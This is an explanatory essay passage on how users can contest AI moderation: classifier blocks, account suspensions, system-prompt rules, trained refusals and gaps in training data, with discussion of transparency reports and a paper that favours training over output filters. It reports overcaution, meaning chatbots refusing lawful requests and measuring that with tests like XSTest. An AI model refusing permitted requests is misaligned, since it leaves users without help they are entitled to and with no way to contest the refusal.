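When a platform deletes a post, the user can base an appeal on a particular text, a date and usually a stated reason. The closest equivalent in an AI system is an output classifier, because it blocks one reply at one moment and can record the score it gave that reply. The company could show the user which rule applied and release the reply if the classifier was wrong.

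Suspending an account under a deployer's terms is also a decision about an identifiable person, but that person needs access to the evidence to contest it. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended social media accounts but could review fewer than 150, because the platforms usually failed to supply the offending post. An AI company that suspends a customer would similarly have to keep the conversations that led to the suspension.

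A reader who can see a system prompt can challenge the rule itself. If the newspaper has told its chatbot never to discuss criminal convictions, the reader can argue that the instruction is too broad, and the newspaper can change it for everyone. When a refusal comes from training, the reader knows that the chatbot declined but has no instruction to dispute. No employee made the decision, and none can reverse it for one person. The company can only retrain the model, so outsiders have to show a pattern of refusals with tests like XSTest.

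Gaps in training data are the hardest to contest, because the reader may never notice them. A chatbot trained on little text about a neighbourhood's history will give a thin answer rather than refuse. The people whose pages a filter removed from the corpus will not know about the removal either. Researchers could measure what the C4 blocklist had removed only because they could examine the data.

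Gahntz suggested in 2023 that AI companies might report how often they reject users' prompts, and why. Such reports would work well for classifiers, whose blocks can be counted, but less well for trained refusals, which someone would first have to identify among ordinary replies. The reports would not show gaps in the training data.

Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, nevertheless argues for putting most of the effort into training. A chatbot has no post to take down, so the paper treats what the model ought to say as the useful question. It also argues that an output filter that often has to intervene is a sign of faults earlier in the system. Forum AI's business is evaluating chatbots, which gives it an interest in this view, but the engineering argument is plausible. A model with better judgment should refuse fewer lawful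 requests than a crude filter would. However, its remaining refusals of lawful requests would be the hardest for users to contest.
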